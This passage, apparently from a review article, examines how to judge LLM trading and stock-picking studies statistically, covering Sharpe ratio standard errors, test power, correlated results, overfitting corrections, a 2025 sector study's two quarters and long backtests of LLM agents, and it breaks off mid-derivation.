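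Sharpe ratios are usually quoted per year. Multiplying a daily ratio and its standard error by $\sqrt{252}$, for 252 trading days, converts both to annual figures, so a standard error of 0.13 becomes about 2. This conversion assumes that daily returns are uncorrelated. Lo found that ignoring correlation between monthly returns could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. R/Finance's *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the US stock market from 2011 to 2020. Even with ten years of data from a strong market, that interval includes both mediocre and excellent ratios.

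### Comparing a portfolio with its index

The comparison between a portfolio and its sector index is more precise than either ratio alone. Both rise and fall with the sector, so much of the error is shared and cancels out. O’Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, gives the full formula, which for small daily ratios reduces to

$$SE(S_p - S_b) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

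where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two series of returns. With a correlation of 0.95 and 60 days, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1/60}$, or about 0.04 per day and 0.65 per year. With a correlation of 0.8 it doubles, to 0.08 and 1.3.

Voronina and colleagues don't report these correlations. A value of 0.95 is plausible for Energy but probably too high for Communication Services, where the portfolios were only about 0.6 times as volatile as the index in the first quarter.

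Suppose a model's portfolio really does have an annual Sharpe ratio 0.5 higher than its index, which would be an impressive and valuable lead. With an annual standard error of 0.65, the usual 5% test requires an observed lead of about 1.96 × 0.65 = 1.27, and the portfolio would reach it only about 12% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test, and researchers often aim for 80%. When power is this low, leads that pass the test also exaggerate the true difference. In this example, any lead large enough to pass in one quarter would be at least two and a half times the true one.

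The formula assumes normal returns that are independent from day to day. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, explain that it fails when extreme returns are common or volatile days cluster. Volatile days did cluster in April 2025. Ledoit and Wolf propose a form of bootstrap that draws random blocks of consecutive days, with repeats allowed, to build a new record as long as the original, then recalculates the difference between the two Sharpe ratios. Each day's portfolio and index returns stay together, which preserves their correlation, and the blocks preserve runs of volatile days. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. If the resulting 95% interval includes zero, the test has not found a difference.

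O'Connor objects that Ledoit and Wolf never discuss statistical power, and that many researchers have used their method on data too limited to detect a difference. One of their examples compares two hedge funds over ten years, and O'Connor calculates that the funds' returns had a correlation of zero. The bootstrap gives a more accurate interval, but a short record still provides little information about the difference.

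In O'Connor's main example, a portfolio has a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15, its benchmark has 0.10, and their correlation is 0.8. The test detects the difference 32% of the time with 30 years of data and 78% of the time with 100 years. Using daily instead of monthly returns barely changes these rates, because the Sharpe ratios and their standard error shrink by the same factor.

### How many years a test needs

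The information ratio leads to a simple rule for the length of a test. Let $m$ be a portfolio's average excess return per year and $TE$ its annual tracking error. After $Y$ independent years, the standard error of the average is $TE/\sqrt{Y}$, so the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is

$$t = \frac{m}{TE/\sqrt{Y}} = IR \times \sqrt{Y}$$

A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. A portfolio with an information ratio of 0.4 takes $(2/0.4)^2 = 25$ years to reach it. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed excess returns.

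| True information ratio | Years until the expected t reaches 2 | Chance of being ahead after one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 50% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 25 | 58% |
| 1 | 4 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 98% |

These lengths are optimistic. After 25 years, a portfolio with an information ratio of 0.4 has an expected t of 2, but its actual t will fall below 2 about half the time. It needs about 49 years to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

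For a single quarter, the rule requires an information ratio of 4. If a sector portfolio has an annual tracking error of 5%, its quarterly tracking error is 2.5%, so it would have to beat the index by 5 percentage points in three months. A model with an information ratio of 0.4 would be ahead after one quarter 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no skill, so a single quarter's results barely distinguish the two.

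Testing many sectors at once can partly make up for having too few years of data, but only to the extent that the sectors' results are independent.

### Twelve models are not twelve tests

The sector study has 132 results per quarter from the models' own portfolios. These provide less information than 132 independent results would, because the models' picks overlap and their results within a sector were similar.

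The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would be as informative as the correlated ones. Suppose that each of $n$ results has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

For independent results it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

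Twelve models with a correlation of 0.8 between their results give 12/9.8, or about 1.2, independent results per sector. Eleven independent sectors would then provide about 13. Testing more models hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would give only 1.25 independent results per sector.

The 0.8 figure is an assumption, since the study doesn't report how strongly the models' excess returns were correlated. The true value could well be higher in Energy, where the models' lists barely differed, and lower in Industrials.

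Treating the sectors as independent also overstates the evidence, because a fall in the share prices of the largest companies can help spread-out portfolios in several sectors at once. If results from different sectors had a correlation of just 0.2, the 132 results would carry about as much information as four independent ones.

This changes the meaning of a winning record. Suppose all twelve models beat the index in the same seven sectors and lost in the other four. They would have 84 wins in 132 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had an even chance, a record at least that good would come up about 0.1% of the time. But the models have really won in seven sectors out of eleven. The probability of winning at least seven of eleven independent coin flips is

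$$\frac{330 + 165 + 55 + 11 + 1}{2^{11}} = \frac{562}{2048} = 27\%$$

Eight wins would still happen by chance 11% of the time, and it takes nine to get below 5%. The same caution applies to a sector where nearly every model loses, although a sector that is weak in both quarters is worth examining more closely.

### Reruns, prompts and the best of many tries

Some of the chance comes from random variation in the model's output, which researchers measure by repeating the whole test. Each repeat is often called a seed, after the number that starts a program's random choices. Tests that replay past markets have measured how far apart the results can be. But every seed uses the same market data, so a hundred seeds over one quarter still cover only one quarter of market history.

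The sector study merged each model's repeated answers into one portfolio, which reduced the effect of random variation between answers. It did not measure how much the results would still vary if the whole procedure were repeated. Three or four complete repeats, each with its own portfolio and return, would have shown this.

If a researcher tries many prompts or settings on the same period and reports the best result, that score partly reflects luck. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make twelve configurations. Five runs of each produce 60 results. Reporting the best single run therefore means choosing among 60 options, rather than the twelve available when choosing the configuration with the best average.

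The best of twelve independent configurations with no skill will beat the index's Sharpe ratio by about 1.6 standard errors on average. With the annual standard error of 0.65 calculated above, that is a lead of about 1.1. The best of 60 would lead by about 1.5. Similar prompts produce similar portfolios, which shrinks the lead. If the twelve results had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best would lead by about 0.5.

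The sector study didn't pick a winner this way, since it published results for all twelve models, but a reader who searches its tables for the best model would be picking one. The search for explanations raises the same issue. Voronina and colleagues examined ten possible reasons for differences in performance, including how concentrated the weights were and how many wrong stocks a model named, and found a relationship only for relative volatility. If none of the ten mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing a test at the 5% significance level.

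### Two corrections for repeated tries

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in a paper of that name, raises the bar according to the number of tries. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ independent strategies would reach by luck:

$$S_0 = s\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

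Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the tries, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\gamma$ is about 0.577 and $e$ is about 2.718. The method then tests the best strategy's ratio $S$ against $S_0$ instead of zero:

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(S - S_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3 S + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}S^2}}\right)$$

Suppose the best of twelve prompts has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.25 over 60 days with normally distributed returns, and the twelve ratios have a standard deviation of 0.08. If we test the best prompt against a ratio of zero, as if it were the only one tried, it gets a value of 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95. Allowing for twelve tries raises the ratio it is tested against to $S_0$ = 0.13 and lowers the value to 0.81, below the threshold.

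$N$ is hard to choose. Twelve rewordings of one prompt are not twelve independent strategies, so setting $N = 12$ would overcorrect. Leaving out prompts that were tried and abandoned would undercorrect, and outsiders usually can't tell how many there were.

The probability of backtest overfitting measures whether choosing the best performer is any use at all. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate it in these steps:

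1. Put the returns of all the configurations in a table, with one row per day and one column per configuration.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks and find the configuration that did best in them.
4. Check how that configuration ranked in the other half.
5. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

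The estimate is the share of cases in which the configuration that performed best in one half finished below the median in the other. In one example, it was 74%. The winning configuration's Sharpe ratio was always positive in the half used to choose it but negative in the other half about 78% of the time.

The method only compares configurations with one another, so the probability can be low even if all of them lose money. It also needs far more data than the sector study has, since cutting 60 days into 16 blocks would leave fewer than four days in each. Bailey and colleagues also cite advice against relying on a single held-out test period when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about four years of daily returns.

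### What 18 studies report

Few studies of LLM trading provide what these checks require. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers published between 2022 and 2026, 13 of which describe trading systems, and judged each paper on six threats to the validity of its results. In 20 of the 108 assessments, the criterion did not apply to the paper. They rated a paper "adequate" on a criterion if it documented everything the criterion asks for.

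| Threat | Papers it applies to | Adequate | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model's memory of the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of stocks or other assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection of configurations and reruns | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Coverage of different market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

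No paper was adequate on any of the first five threats. The number of papers that were adequate on market periods is uncertain, because the review's table lists six and its text lists only four. To qualify, a paper only had to define at least two periods and report their results separately.

The statistical checks that papers do report often address the wrong problem. FinMem, which describes a trading agent with a layered memory, reports five trials and a significance test. But its developers had chosen the risk setting with the highest return in the test period, and repeating the trials doesn't correct for that choice. Xu and colleagues found no paper that corrected for the number of configurations tried, whether with the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting or another method.

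Most of the tests were also short. Of ten papers that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test that lasted a year. In a test shorter than a year, even a portfolio with an excellent information ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic below 1.

The labels describe what the papers disclose, so a paper marked "not reported" may have handled the problem well without saying so. An adequate label also doesn't show that the work was done correctly. Xu and colleagues refined their criteria during the review, so the counts involve some judgement, but a few borderline decisions would not easily explain zeros on five of the six threats.

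## What happened in the two quarters of 2025

Voronina and colleagues report in their sector study that the portfolios the models weighted themselves had higher Sharpe ratios than the index in almost every sector from January to March 2025, but in far fewer sectors from April to June. Two quarters are too short to measure a model's skill, but a change this large needs an explanation.

The change was smaller on cumulative return, which the study measures by a portfolio's average level over the quarter. The table lists the sectors described as weak in the paper's text.

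| Score | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | Industrials, Consumer Staples | Consumer Discretionary, Consumer Staples, Communication Services, Utilities |
| Sharpe ratio | None named | Energy, Consumer Staples, Health Care, Utilities |

The paper gives the four sectors that lost on Sharpe ratio as examples, so there may have been others. Consumer Staples and Utilities did badly on both scores in the second quarter. For the other four sectors in the right-hand column, the result depends on which score is used.

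### Energy, a winner on one score and a loser on the other

Voronina and colleagues name Energy, Financials and Information Technology as the three most robust sectors on cumulative return. In these sectors, every model had at least one portfolio out of five that beat the index in each quarter. But Energy clearly lost to the index on the Sharpe ratio in the second quarter.

The definitions of beta and alpha show what that loss means. Beta equals a portfolio's relative volatility multiplied by its correlation $\rho$ with the index. Substituting this into the formula for alpha and dividing by the portfolio's volatility gives

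$$S_p = \rho\, S_b + \frac{\alpha}{\sigma_p}$$

The Energy index had a daily Sharpe ratio of −0.065 in the second quarter. A portfolio with zero alpha and a 0.95 correlation with the index would have scored −0.062, slightly better than the index, so a portfolio that scored worse than the index must have had negative alpha. The Energy portfolios were about 1.3 times as volatile as their index, but this can't explain a lower Sharpe ratio, because the ratio already adjusts for volatility. The stocks the portfolios held in place of the largest oil companies did worse than their exposure to the sector implied.

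The same formula makes some of the first quarter's wins less impressive. Four sector indexes had negative Sharpe ratios that quarter, so a portfolio with no alpha would have beaten them. But three indexes also had negative ratios in the second quarter, so this advantage was nearly as common then and can't explain the drop in wins.

Energy's strong cumulative return is harder to explain. The Energy index lost 13.7% in April alone, according to *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2025) by SIFMA, a trade association for US securities firms, and more volatile portfolios would normally have fallen further that month. It therefore seems unlikely that the portfolio led early and fell behind late, which could have given it a high average level and a poor Sharpe ratio. Perhaps the wins came from one of the other four portfolios rather than the model-weighted one. The study's daily portfolio values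 would show which explanation is right.

### How stable and how volatile the quarters were

The labels "stable" and "volatile" each fit only part of a quarter. The table shows the S&P 500's closing levels through the half-year. The levels come from SIFMA, except in the last row, which uses Romulus and Paluzzi in *Research Quarterly*.

| Date in 2025 | S&P 500 | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
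| 2 January | 5,869 | |
| 19 February | 6,144 | +4.7% |
| 31 March | 5,612 | −8.7% |
| 2 April | 5,671 | +1.1% |
| 8 April | 4,983 | −12.1% |
| 30 April | 5,569 | +11.8% |
| 30 June | 6,205 | +11.4% |

The first quarter was calm until the S&P 500's record close on 19 February. The index then fell 10% in 16 trading days, a drop usually called a correction (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *The Market Measure*, 2025). The "stable" quarter ended as the index's worst since 2022 (French, *US STOCKS-S&P, Nasdaq post big quarterly percentage drops on Trump tariff turmoil*, 2025).

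On 2 April, after the market closed, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from about 90 countries. The S&P 500 lost 10.5% over the next two days, its steepest two-day fall since March 2020, and Nelesen notes in *Terrible Twos* that every sector fell. By 8 April the index was 18.9% below its February record (Krauskopf and Ahmed, 2025, *S&P 500 record fueled by earnings strength, easing tariff fear*). The next day, Trump paused most of the higher tariffs for 90 days and the index rose 9.5%. It passed its February record on 27 June, and the "volatile" quarter was the index's best since December 2023, as Towfighi reported for CNN.

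The VIX, an index of how much volatility option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next 30 days, gives a similar picture. It averaged 18.5 in the first quarter, according to SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2025), and 23.6 in the second. The monthly averages show that April accounts for most of the difference:

| January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 | 17.1 | 21.8 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 18.2 |

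The average was higher in March, which falls in the "stable" quarter, than in May or June. SIFMA's February edition puts the average for January and February 12.9% below the average since 1990, which implies a long-run average of about 19.4. June was calmer than that long-run average.

### A crash or a recovery

The second quarter had 62 trading days. The crash lasted four trading days, from 3 to 8 April, and 56 came after the low. The quarter therefore tests a portfolio in both a crash and a recovery, but the study's scores weight the two very differently.

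The average level gives the crash much more weight than the later gains. In the Sharpe ratio, the average return weights every day equally, so it mostly reflects the recovery. The volatility in the denominator is calculated from squared returns, so it mostly reflects the crash and the first days after it. The S&P 500 moved by roughly −4.8%, −6.0%, +9.5% and −3.5% on four days between 3 and 10 April. Even if it had moved by 1% on each of the quarter's other 58 days, those four days would have made up nearly three-quarters of the total squared returns.

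The Sharpe ratio results worsened more than the average level, which weakly suggests that the portfolios fell behind mainly in the recovery. If they had mainly failed in the crash, the average level should have worsened more. In the Sharpe ratio, a poor day in June lowers the average return as much as a poor day in early April. The evidence is weak because the Sharpe ratio also depends on volatility, and because the portfolios had so many Sharpe ratio wins in the first quarter that the number had further to fall.

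### Too few crises in the training data

Voronina and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to adapt when the market changed because their training data contained few examples of crises. Bloomberg's *The Stock Market's Wild 2025 Roller-Coaster Ride in Six Charts* (2025) notes that in April the VIX rose above 50 for only the second time since the financial crisis.

If this explanation is right, the portfolios should do badly whenever the market falls sharply, and worst on the days of the fall. The correction of February and March is limited evidence against it. The S&P 500 lost 8.7% between its record and the end of March, but the models' portfolios had better Sharpe ratios than most of their sector indexes over the quarter.

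The models also had no change to adapt to, since their prompts contained no news. Events that are rare in price data are not necessarily rare in text, which is what LLMs mainly learn from. The crashes of 2008 and 2020, for example, must be among the most written-about episodes in financial history.

A weaker version of the idea might still be true. Training on mostly favourable years could lead a model to prefer companies that do well in good times and are fragile in bad ones, even if nobody tells it that bad times have come. If so, the models' portfolios should have fallen well behind the index between 3 and 8 April, and the study's daily data could show whether they did.

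### The return of the largest companies

Another explanation is the portfolios' weighting, which could matter even if the models' ability didn't change. The portfolios spread their money more evenly than a cap-weighted index. This helps when the largest companies lag, as in the first quarter, when the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 fell by 12% as a group, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. It hurts when the largest companies lead, and Preston reports in *TalkingPoints* that the very largest did so again in the second quarter.

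*SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio, 2025) found that 62% of the S&P 500's members beat the index in the first quarter, but only 29% did in the second. A portfolio of randomly chosen stocks would probably have gone from beating the index to trailing it, even without a tariff shock.

This explanation accounts for the weak results on cumulative return in Consumer Discretionary, where Amazon and Tesla dominate the index, and in Communication Services, where Alphabet and Meta do. It may also explain why the Sharpe ratio changed more than the average level. The largest companies' losses in the first quarter came mostly after 19 February, and Ganti and colleagues report that these companies led in the latter part of the second quarter. Both shifts came late enough to have less effect on the average level.

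Information Technology doesn't fit this explanation, because nearly every model had at least one portfolio there with a higher average level than the index. Three companies made up about 59% of that index, so it should have been the hardest to beat once they recovered. The sectors that did badly on the Sharpe ratio don't include the technology giants either, although the largest oil, drug and retail companies could have had the same effect on a smaller scale.

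Choosing strong companies can't explain the pattern. All twelve models listed high-quality market leaders as a reason for their portfolios. But Morningstar's *13 Charts on Q1's Dramatic Rotation in Stocks* shows that an index of companies it describes as having the most durable competitive advantages fell 6.6% in the first quarter, and Morningstar later reported that the index gained 13.9% in the second. The index trailed the whole market in the quarter when the models' portfolios did well and beat it in the quarter when they did badly. The results probably depend more on how much money a portfolio puts in the very largest companies than on whether it includes them.

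### Too little risk

Voronina and colleagues could link performance to only one factor, relative volatility. Weak portfolios tended to be less volatile than their index, and the researchers infer that these portfolios took too little risk to earn a higher return.

The next table shows each sector's relative volatility, averaged over the twelve models, and the average level of its index, which is set to 1 at the start of the quarter. "Weak" marks sectors that the paper describes as weak on cumulative return.

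| Sector | Index level, Q1 | Relative volatility, Q1 | Index level, Q2 | Relative volatility, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology | 0.962 | 0.99 | 1.068 | 1.06 |
| Consumer Discretionary | 0.973 | 0.64 | 1.029 | 0.77 (weak) |
| Communication Services | 1.016 | 0.62 | 1.046 | 0.85 (weak) |
| Utilities | 1.022 | 1.77 | 1.005 | 0.83 (weak) |
| Industrials | 1.029 | 0.86 (weak) | 1.034 | 0.96 |
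| Real Estate | 1.031 | 1.02 | 0.978 | 1.10 |
| Consumer Staples | 1.032 | 0.90 (weak) | 1.000 | 0.86 (weak) |
| Energy | 1.037 | 1.06 | 0.882 | 1.32 |
| Financials | 1.039 | 1.14 | 0.993 | 1.34 |
| Materials | 1.050 | 1.04 | 0.983 | 1.19 |
| Health Care | 1.055 | 1.19 | 0.939 | 1.10 |

In the second quarter, the four weak sectors were the four with the lowest relative volatility. In the first quarter, the two weak sectors had the third and fourth lowest. Consumer Discretionary and Communication Services had the lowest relative volatility that quarter but were not among the weak sectors. Both of their indexes ended the quarter lower, and a less volatile portfolio has the advantage in a falling sector.

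So taking little risk helps explain which sectors lost, but not why the models lost more often in the second quarter. Relative volatility rose in eight of the eleven sectors that quarter, when it should have fallen if too little risk were the reason for the decline.

The link between risk and reward was also unusually weak in the first quarter. An index of the S&P 500's least volatile stocks returned 7% while the S&P 500 lost 4.3%. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, the low-volatility index had risen while the S&P 500 fell in only one earlier quarter of its 56-quarter history.

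Low relative volatility may partly reflect small holdings of the largest companies. A portfolio with much less Tesla and Amazon than the Consumer Discretionary index will usually be less volatile than the index, and it will also miss most of any rebound in those two companies. In that sector, taking too little risk and holding too little of the largest companies are therefore nearly the same explanation.

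The Utilities figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The portfolios were the same in both quarters, yet the relative volatility of Grok 3's portfolio fell from 2.13 to 0.55, and the four models with the lowest ratios in the first quarter had the four highest in the second. A few stocks behaving differently could explain some of this, but a nearly complete reversal with fixed holdings looks more like a calculation error.

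Without Utilities, the three remaining weak sectors in the second quarter still had the three lowest ratios out of ten. The probability of a match that good by chance is 1 in 120. But the study tested ten explanations, and if they are independent, at least one would match that well by chance about 8% of the time.

### Holdings that could not change

The models could not revise their portfolios after 2 April. A manager who sold on 3 April might have avoided part of the fall, but one who sold on 8 April would have missed the 9.5% jump the next day.

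Fixed holdings can't be the whole explanation, because sector indexes aren't adjusted in response to news either. Their members change rarely, and their weights follow market values rather than judgements about tariffs. Being passive therefore gives neither the portfolios nor the indexes a clear advantage.

The study's Sharpe ratio formula applies the same weights to each day's stock returns, which amounts to resetting the portfolio to its original weights every day. In a cap-weighted index, rising stocks instead take up a growing share. Daily resetting slightly lowers returns when the same stocks keep winning, as the largest companies did late in the second quarter, and slightly raises them when prices swing back and forth. Over a single quarter, the net effect is usually small.

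Fixed holdings matter more when the winning stocks change. Information Technology had the lowest average index level of the eleven sectors in the first quarter (0.962) and the highest in the second (1.068). Health Care went from the highest (1.055) to the second lowest (0.939). The rank correlation between the sectors' index levels in the two quarters is −0.83, close to a complete reversal.

Comparing each portfolio with its own sector removes the direct effect of this reversal, but similar shifts happened within sectors. Morningstar reports that fast-growing companies lagged cheap ones in the first quarter and outperformed them in the second. Any fixed preference that paid off in one quarter was therefore likely to cost money in the next. Voronina and colleagues compared a stable market with a volatile one, but they also unintentionally compared two markets with nearly opposite winners.

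### Leaked knowledge and chance

Leakage of first-quarter data into the models' training could have added some wins, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, the models whose training data may have reached into 2025 should have done best, but no model consistently led.

The number of sectors with weak results on cumulative return rose from two in the first quarter to four in the second, but it is hard to rule out chance as the reason. If the six weak results had fallen at random among the 22 combinations of sector and quarter, at least four would have landed in the second quarter 32% of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because this calculation treats sectors as independent and they aren't.

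Sharpe ratio wins fell from almost every sector to far fewer. The drop looks too large for chance if each sector is a separate test, but one common influence, such as the performance of the largest companies, can move many sectors at once. In that case there were only two observations, and a good quarter followed by a bad one is not surprising.

### Calculations that could separate the explanations

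Most of these explanations could be tested with the portfolios that Voronina and colleagues already have and with public or licensed market data.

| Calculation | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Score 1–8 April and 9 April–30 June separately | Losses to the index concentrated in the first period would support fragile picks; losses in the second would support the return of the largest companies |
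| Split the first quarter at 19 February | Losses during the correction would support a general weakness in falling markets |
| Replace the benchmark with the equal-weighted sector index | If the decline disappears, the largest companies caused it |
| Estimate each portfolio's beta and alpha against its sector index | If alpha is similar in both quarters, exposure to the sector caused the change in returns |
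| Leave out the five models with overlapping or unstated training data | If first-quarter wins become much rarer among the rest, memory contributed |
| Score the same portfolios in later quarters | If wins don't follow volatility or the largest companies' returns, the pattern of 2025 was probably chance |

The equal-weighted benchmark is probably the best place to start. It needs only eleven more return series per quarter, and it tests the explanation that best fits the broad market data. Information Technology would be the most interesting sector, because the models' portfolios there did well on cumulative return in both quarters while holding far less of the three largest companies than the index did.

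Scoring the same portfolios over later quarters would add the most evidence. Five full quarters passed between July 2025 and September 2026, and the last three began after the study came out, so the models can't have used training data from those three quarters to pick stocks. The portfolios may need small corrections for mergers and delisted companies, but researchers wouldn't need to prompt the models again.

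Only testing the effect of fixed holdings requires querying the models again. A researcher could give each model the news up to 8 April 2025, let it revise its portfolio, and compare the revised portfolio with the original. The test would need the original models or others with equally old training data, because a current model's training data may include the market's recovery.

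## Replayed tests in rallies, bear markets and crashes

The sector study's two quarters included one correction and one four-day crash, too little to show how models perform in bad markets. Backtests that replay past years cover many more kinds of market, but they involve a different task. The sector study's models picked stocks once and stayed fully invested. In the replays, an LLM agent makes new decisions every day or week, and it can sell its stocks and hold cash. Its return therefore depends on how much stock it holds as well as which stocks it picks.

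### Twenty years of single stocks

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these tests, covering 2004 to 2024. Its framework, FINSABER, replays older methods and two existing trading systems, FinMem, the agent with a layered memory, and FinAgent, which adds tools and price charts. Both systems follow one stock at a time and use the company's prices, news and filings to decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell it. In the long test, they ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

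The team began by repeating a test in which FinMem had looked impressive, on four well-known stocks from October 2022 to April 2023.

| Stock | FinMem, as first reported | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Holding the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% | +43.1% |
| Amazon | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% | +21.2% |

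Every rerun earned less than the reported figure, and the larger GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini on three of the four stocks. Chance probably has a large effect on results that vary this much between two versions of the same system.

The four companies are also a poor sample because they are famous partly for how well their shares did. For the main test, the researchers therefore chose new stocks every year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left it. They used four selection methods, including picking five stocks at random and picking those with the strongest recent gains. The systems traded each stock separately. The table gives average annual returns and Sharpe ratios for two of the four methods.

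| How the stocks were chosen | Holding the stocks | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random (91 stocks in all) | 6.7%, Sharpe 0.32 | −0.1%, Sharpe −0.25 | 4.5%, Sharpe 0.09 |
| Strongest recent gains (84 stocks) | 9.9%, Sharpe 0.38 | 3.6%, Sharpe 0.03 | 14.0%, Sharpe 0.10 |

GPT-4o-mini's training data covered most of these years, which should have helped FinMem and FinAgent, but both trailed a strategy that involves no decisions. FinMem also traded far too much. Its commissions, as a share of its portfolio, were five to nine times FinAgent's.

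FinAgent's Sharpe ratio among recent winners looks odd in the table. It was much lower than the ratio for holding the stocks, even though FinAgent earned more with lower volatility (31% against 37%). This is probably because the researchers averaged the Sharpe ratios of many separate tests, and a few huge gains can raise the average return without raising the average ratio much.

Idle periods distort the average further, because lower volatility makes a negative Sharpe ratio worse. In FINSABER's return formula, cash earns nothing, while the Sharpe ratio subtracts a risk-free rate of 3%. A system that barely trades and gains 1% in a year with 2% volatility therefore has a Sharpe ratio of −1, which is worse than the −0.58 of a stock that loses 20% with 40% volatility. This probably explains how FinAgent averaged a gain of 16.8% a year on Netflix with a Sharpe ratio of −0.51.

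### Too cautious in rising markets, too aggressive in falling ones

Li and colleagues sorted the years by the S&P 500's return. Bull years gained at least 20%, bear years lost at least 20%, and the rest were sideways. Holding the stocks had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 in bull years, 0.48 in sideways years and −0.28 in bear years. FinAgent's ratio was 0.12 in bull years and −0.38 in bear years, and FinMem's was −0.19 and −0.97. A few older methods, including ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast based on past prices, had positive ratios in all three kinds of year.

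The researchers conclude that the LLM systems take too little risk when markets rise and too much when they fall. Buying after prices rise and selling after they fall could produce both mistakes. An agent that trades this way would sell during dips in a rising market and miss the recoveries. In a falling market, it would buy during short rallies, just before the next drop.

The evidence that the systems were too cautious is fairly good. Their betas ranged from 0.20 to 0.76, depending on the system and the stock selection method, so they captured only part of any rise in the market. None of the four alphas in the paper was statistically significant. The highest was FinAgent's 6.6% a year among recent winners (p = 0.35).

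The evidence for too much aggression is weaker. From 2004 to 2023, the S&P 500 lost at least 20% in only one calendar year, 2008, so the bear-market result comes from a single crisis. FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was just 0.10 below the stocks' that year, compared with 0.49 below in bull years. Holding cash can also produce a very negative Sharpe ratio, so the ratio alone can't distinguish excessive risk-taking from inactivity.

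Charts of individual stocks offer a little evidence on whether the agents traded recklessly. While trading the tractor maker Deere in the 2008 crisis, FinMem's portfolio fell to almost 75% below its peak, compared with about 50% for the S&P 500. That looks reckless, though Deere's own shares would have been a fairer comparison than the index. FinAgent's settings may also have mattered, because the researchers ran it with its preference set to "aggressive trader".

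### Six newer models in three markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, gives newer models a whole portfolio to manage. An agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of the 56 large US stocks on the benchmark's list. After every fifth trading day, it receives its current holdings, price indicators, recent headlines and a label for the state of the market, ranging from "risk-on" to "risk-off". It then places orders for the next morning. Uninvested cash earns the return on short-term government bills.

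Six models made 91 runs, 48 with company names and dates hidden and 43 with real ones. The table gives average returns for the hidden-name runs. The three Claude models had only one run per period, and the other three had several.

| | Rally, January to November 2026 | Bear market, 2022 | Crash and rebound, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
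| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models trailed the fund in the rally and beat it in the bear market. In 2020, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it, in a single run. Two runs that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so one run per model is weak evidence for a ranking.

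The trend-following rule, which buys stocks when their recent average price rises above their longer-run average, beat every agent in 2026 and 2020. But Wang tested five textbook rules, and the other four all trailed the S&P 500 fund in 2026. Someone choosing a rule in advance could easily have picked one of those four. Survivorship bias in the stock list also helped the trend-following rule in 2020.

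### How much of the difference was cash

On an average day, the agents had 57% of their money in stocks in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020. This alone explains most of the bear-market result. Let $w$ be the share in stocks, $R_m$ the return of the S&P 500 fund and $R_L$ the return of the 56 listed stocks held in equal amounts. Ignoring interest on cash, an agent's lead over the fund splits into three parts:

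$$R_a - R_m = -(1-w)R_m + w(R_L - R_m) + \text{remainder}$$

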